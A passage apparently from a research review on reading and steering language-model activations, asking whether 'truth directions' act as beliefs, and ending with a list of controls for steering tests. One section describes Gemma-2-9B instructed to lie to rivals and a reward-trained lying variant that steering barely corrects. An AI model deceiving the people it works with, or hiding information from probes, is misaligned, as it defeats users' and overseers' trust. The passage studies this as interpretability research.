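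*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering during training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points. The four tasks were built on contrasts in answer format. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 in every model. Pushes along the same directions had no more effect than random pushes of equal length in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, and larger pushes did not help. In four of the other five combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the right answer less likely.

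This is weak evidence about truth directions. At step 1,000, when Xun's probes were nearly perfect, Ravfogel and colleagues' probe for true contexts in Pythia-6.9B was still at chance, so Xun's targets must have been much easier to represent than truth. Xun also steered only along the classifier's direction, and steering along the mean-difference direction might have worked. The measurement was also coarse for the two largest models. Random pushes typically changed their answer scores by about 0.03, while the largest effect of a probe direction in any model was 0.016.

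### Why a failed push does not show that a model ignores truth

Steering along a direction can fail even if the model uses the concept, because later layers respond to only a few of the possible changes in an activation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured this for 50 general concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive mainly to roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of those available, and these directions changed with the context. Moving an activation along a mean difference affected the output 26% more than moving it along a linear probe. When Shafran and Geva confined the probes to the sensitive directions, median steering improved by 17% to 118%, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

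They also found that about 95% of the probability added by moderate pushes went to words already in the model's top 2.5%. A push towards truth may therefore not raise the probability of a correct answer that starts out very unlikely.

Tool use is an extreme example of the gap between reading and steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on Llama-3.1-70B, steering to suppress tool calls left an average of 1.24 calls with a probe that had a perfect AUROC, and 0.24 with a mean difference that had an AUROC of 0.95. Both steering vectors had the same length.

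But the mean difference isn't always the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when two instructions conflicted, such as a request for JSON and one for plain text. The mean difference separated the cases best but raised the rate of following the intended instruction only from 13% to 16%. The average of four separate probes raised it to 53%. A null result is therefore inconclusive even when the steering used the mean difference.

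Deleting a direction can provide evidence that a model uses it, even when steering with it fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 study of medical questions, could predict a model's failures from its activations but could not correct them by steering. Erasing the predictive information still reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model was using it.

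### A better truth probe with a weaker effect

Jayabahu steered models in the game where they should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The target was a bit stated in the prompt, not a fact about the world. One direction came from ally trials alone. The other came from both kinds of trial and was the better truth probe on rival trials.

When instructed to deceive rivals, Gemma-2-9B answered truthfully without steering on 42% of rival trials whose true bit was 1. With steering at layer 32, this figure ranged from 37% to 52% along the better truth direction and from 16% to 93% along the ally-only direction. In the model trained by reward to lie, steering along the better truth direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Perhaps the ally-only direction steers better because it mostly tracks the answer the model is about to give.

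At layer 24 of the instructed model, pushes along either direction determined every answer when they were nearly as long as the activation itself. A positive push made the model answer 1 every time, which was truthful when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0. A negative push made it answer 0 every time.

Control of this kind is poor evidence for belief. If steering convinced the model that the bit was 1 and it still lied to rivals, it should have told them 0. The steering may also have disrupted the lying, and Jayabahu concludes that the tests cannot distinguish a bias towards one answer from use of the bit. The steering runs included only rivals. Adding ally trials would help, because a changed belief should move the answers to allies and rivals in opposite directions, while a bias should move them the same way.

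Deleting directions was also inconclusive, because the model could have been using copies of the bit that were left. In the reward-trained Gemma model, removing the direction left behavior unchanged, but a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly from what remained. Even after Jayabahu removed eight directions, the bit was still partly readable.

### Why a successful push does not show that a direction is a belief

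Random pushes can also change answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, random pushes raised abstention on uncertain errors by up to 9 points. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events, and a random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths, though the chosen direction still did much better. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), however, random pushes had no systematic effect on how often Qwen3-4B abstained.

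Steering success also depends on how the strength is set. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered a model at a fixed strength, but could do so effectively when the researchers trained the strength to vary with the context. Even single neurons worked this way. Much of the control then comes from the training, so successful steering doesn't show what the direction represents.

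Steering can also appear to succeed when the model is producing broken text. In one setting of *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the raw rate at which the model followed the intended instruction rose to 28%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

Matching the length of a random push to that of a push along a concept direction does not make the comparison fair. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strongest setting, perplexity was 13.9 after a push along a fabrication direction and at most 5.9 after random pushes. The concept push may therefore change more answers partly because it does more general damage.

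### Controls for a convincing test

A steering test of whether a truth direction works as a belief needs at least these controls:

- Steer along a classifier and a mean difference, at several layers and strengths, so that a null result does not depend on one poor choice. Pick the best setting on one set of questions and report its effect on another.
- Compare the result with many random directions that have the same side effect on unrelated text, as well as the same length.
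- Keep the push within the range that activations normally cover, for example by copying a component from one statement's activation to another's, as Emneby and colleagues did.
- Check that the steered text is still fluent and relevant.
- Push both ways, and include cases where truth and the favored answer differ, such as questions that ask whether a statement is false.
- After deleting a direction, fit a new probe to confirm that the information has gone. If it has not, unchanged behavior means nothing.
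- Measure consequences that the model has to work out for itself, as in the menu example, rather than only the verdict on the edited sentence.
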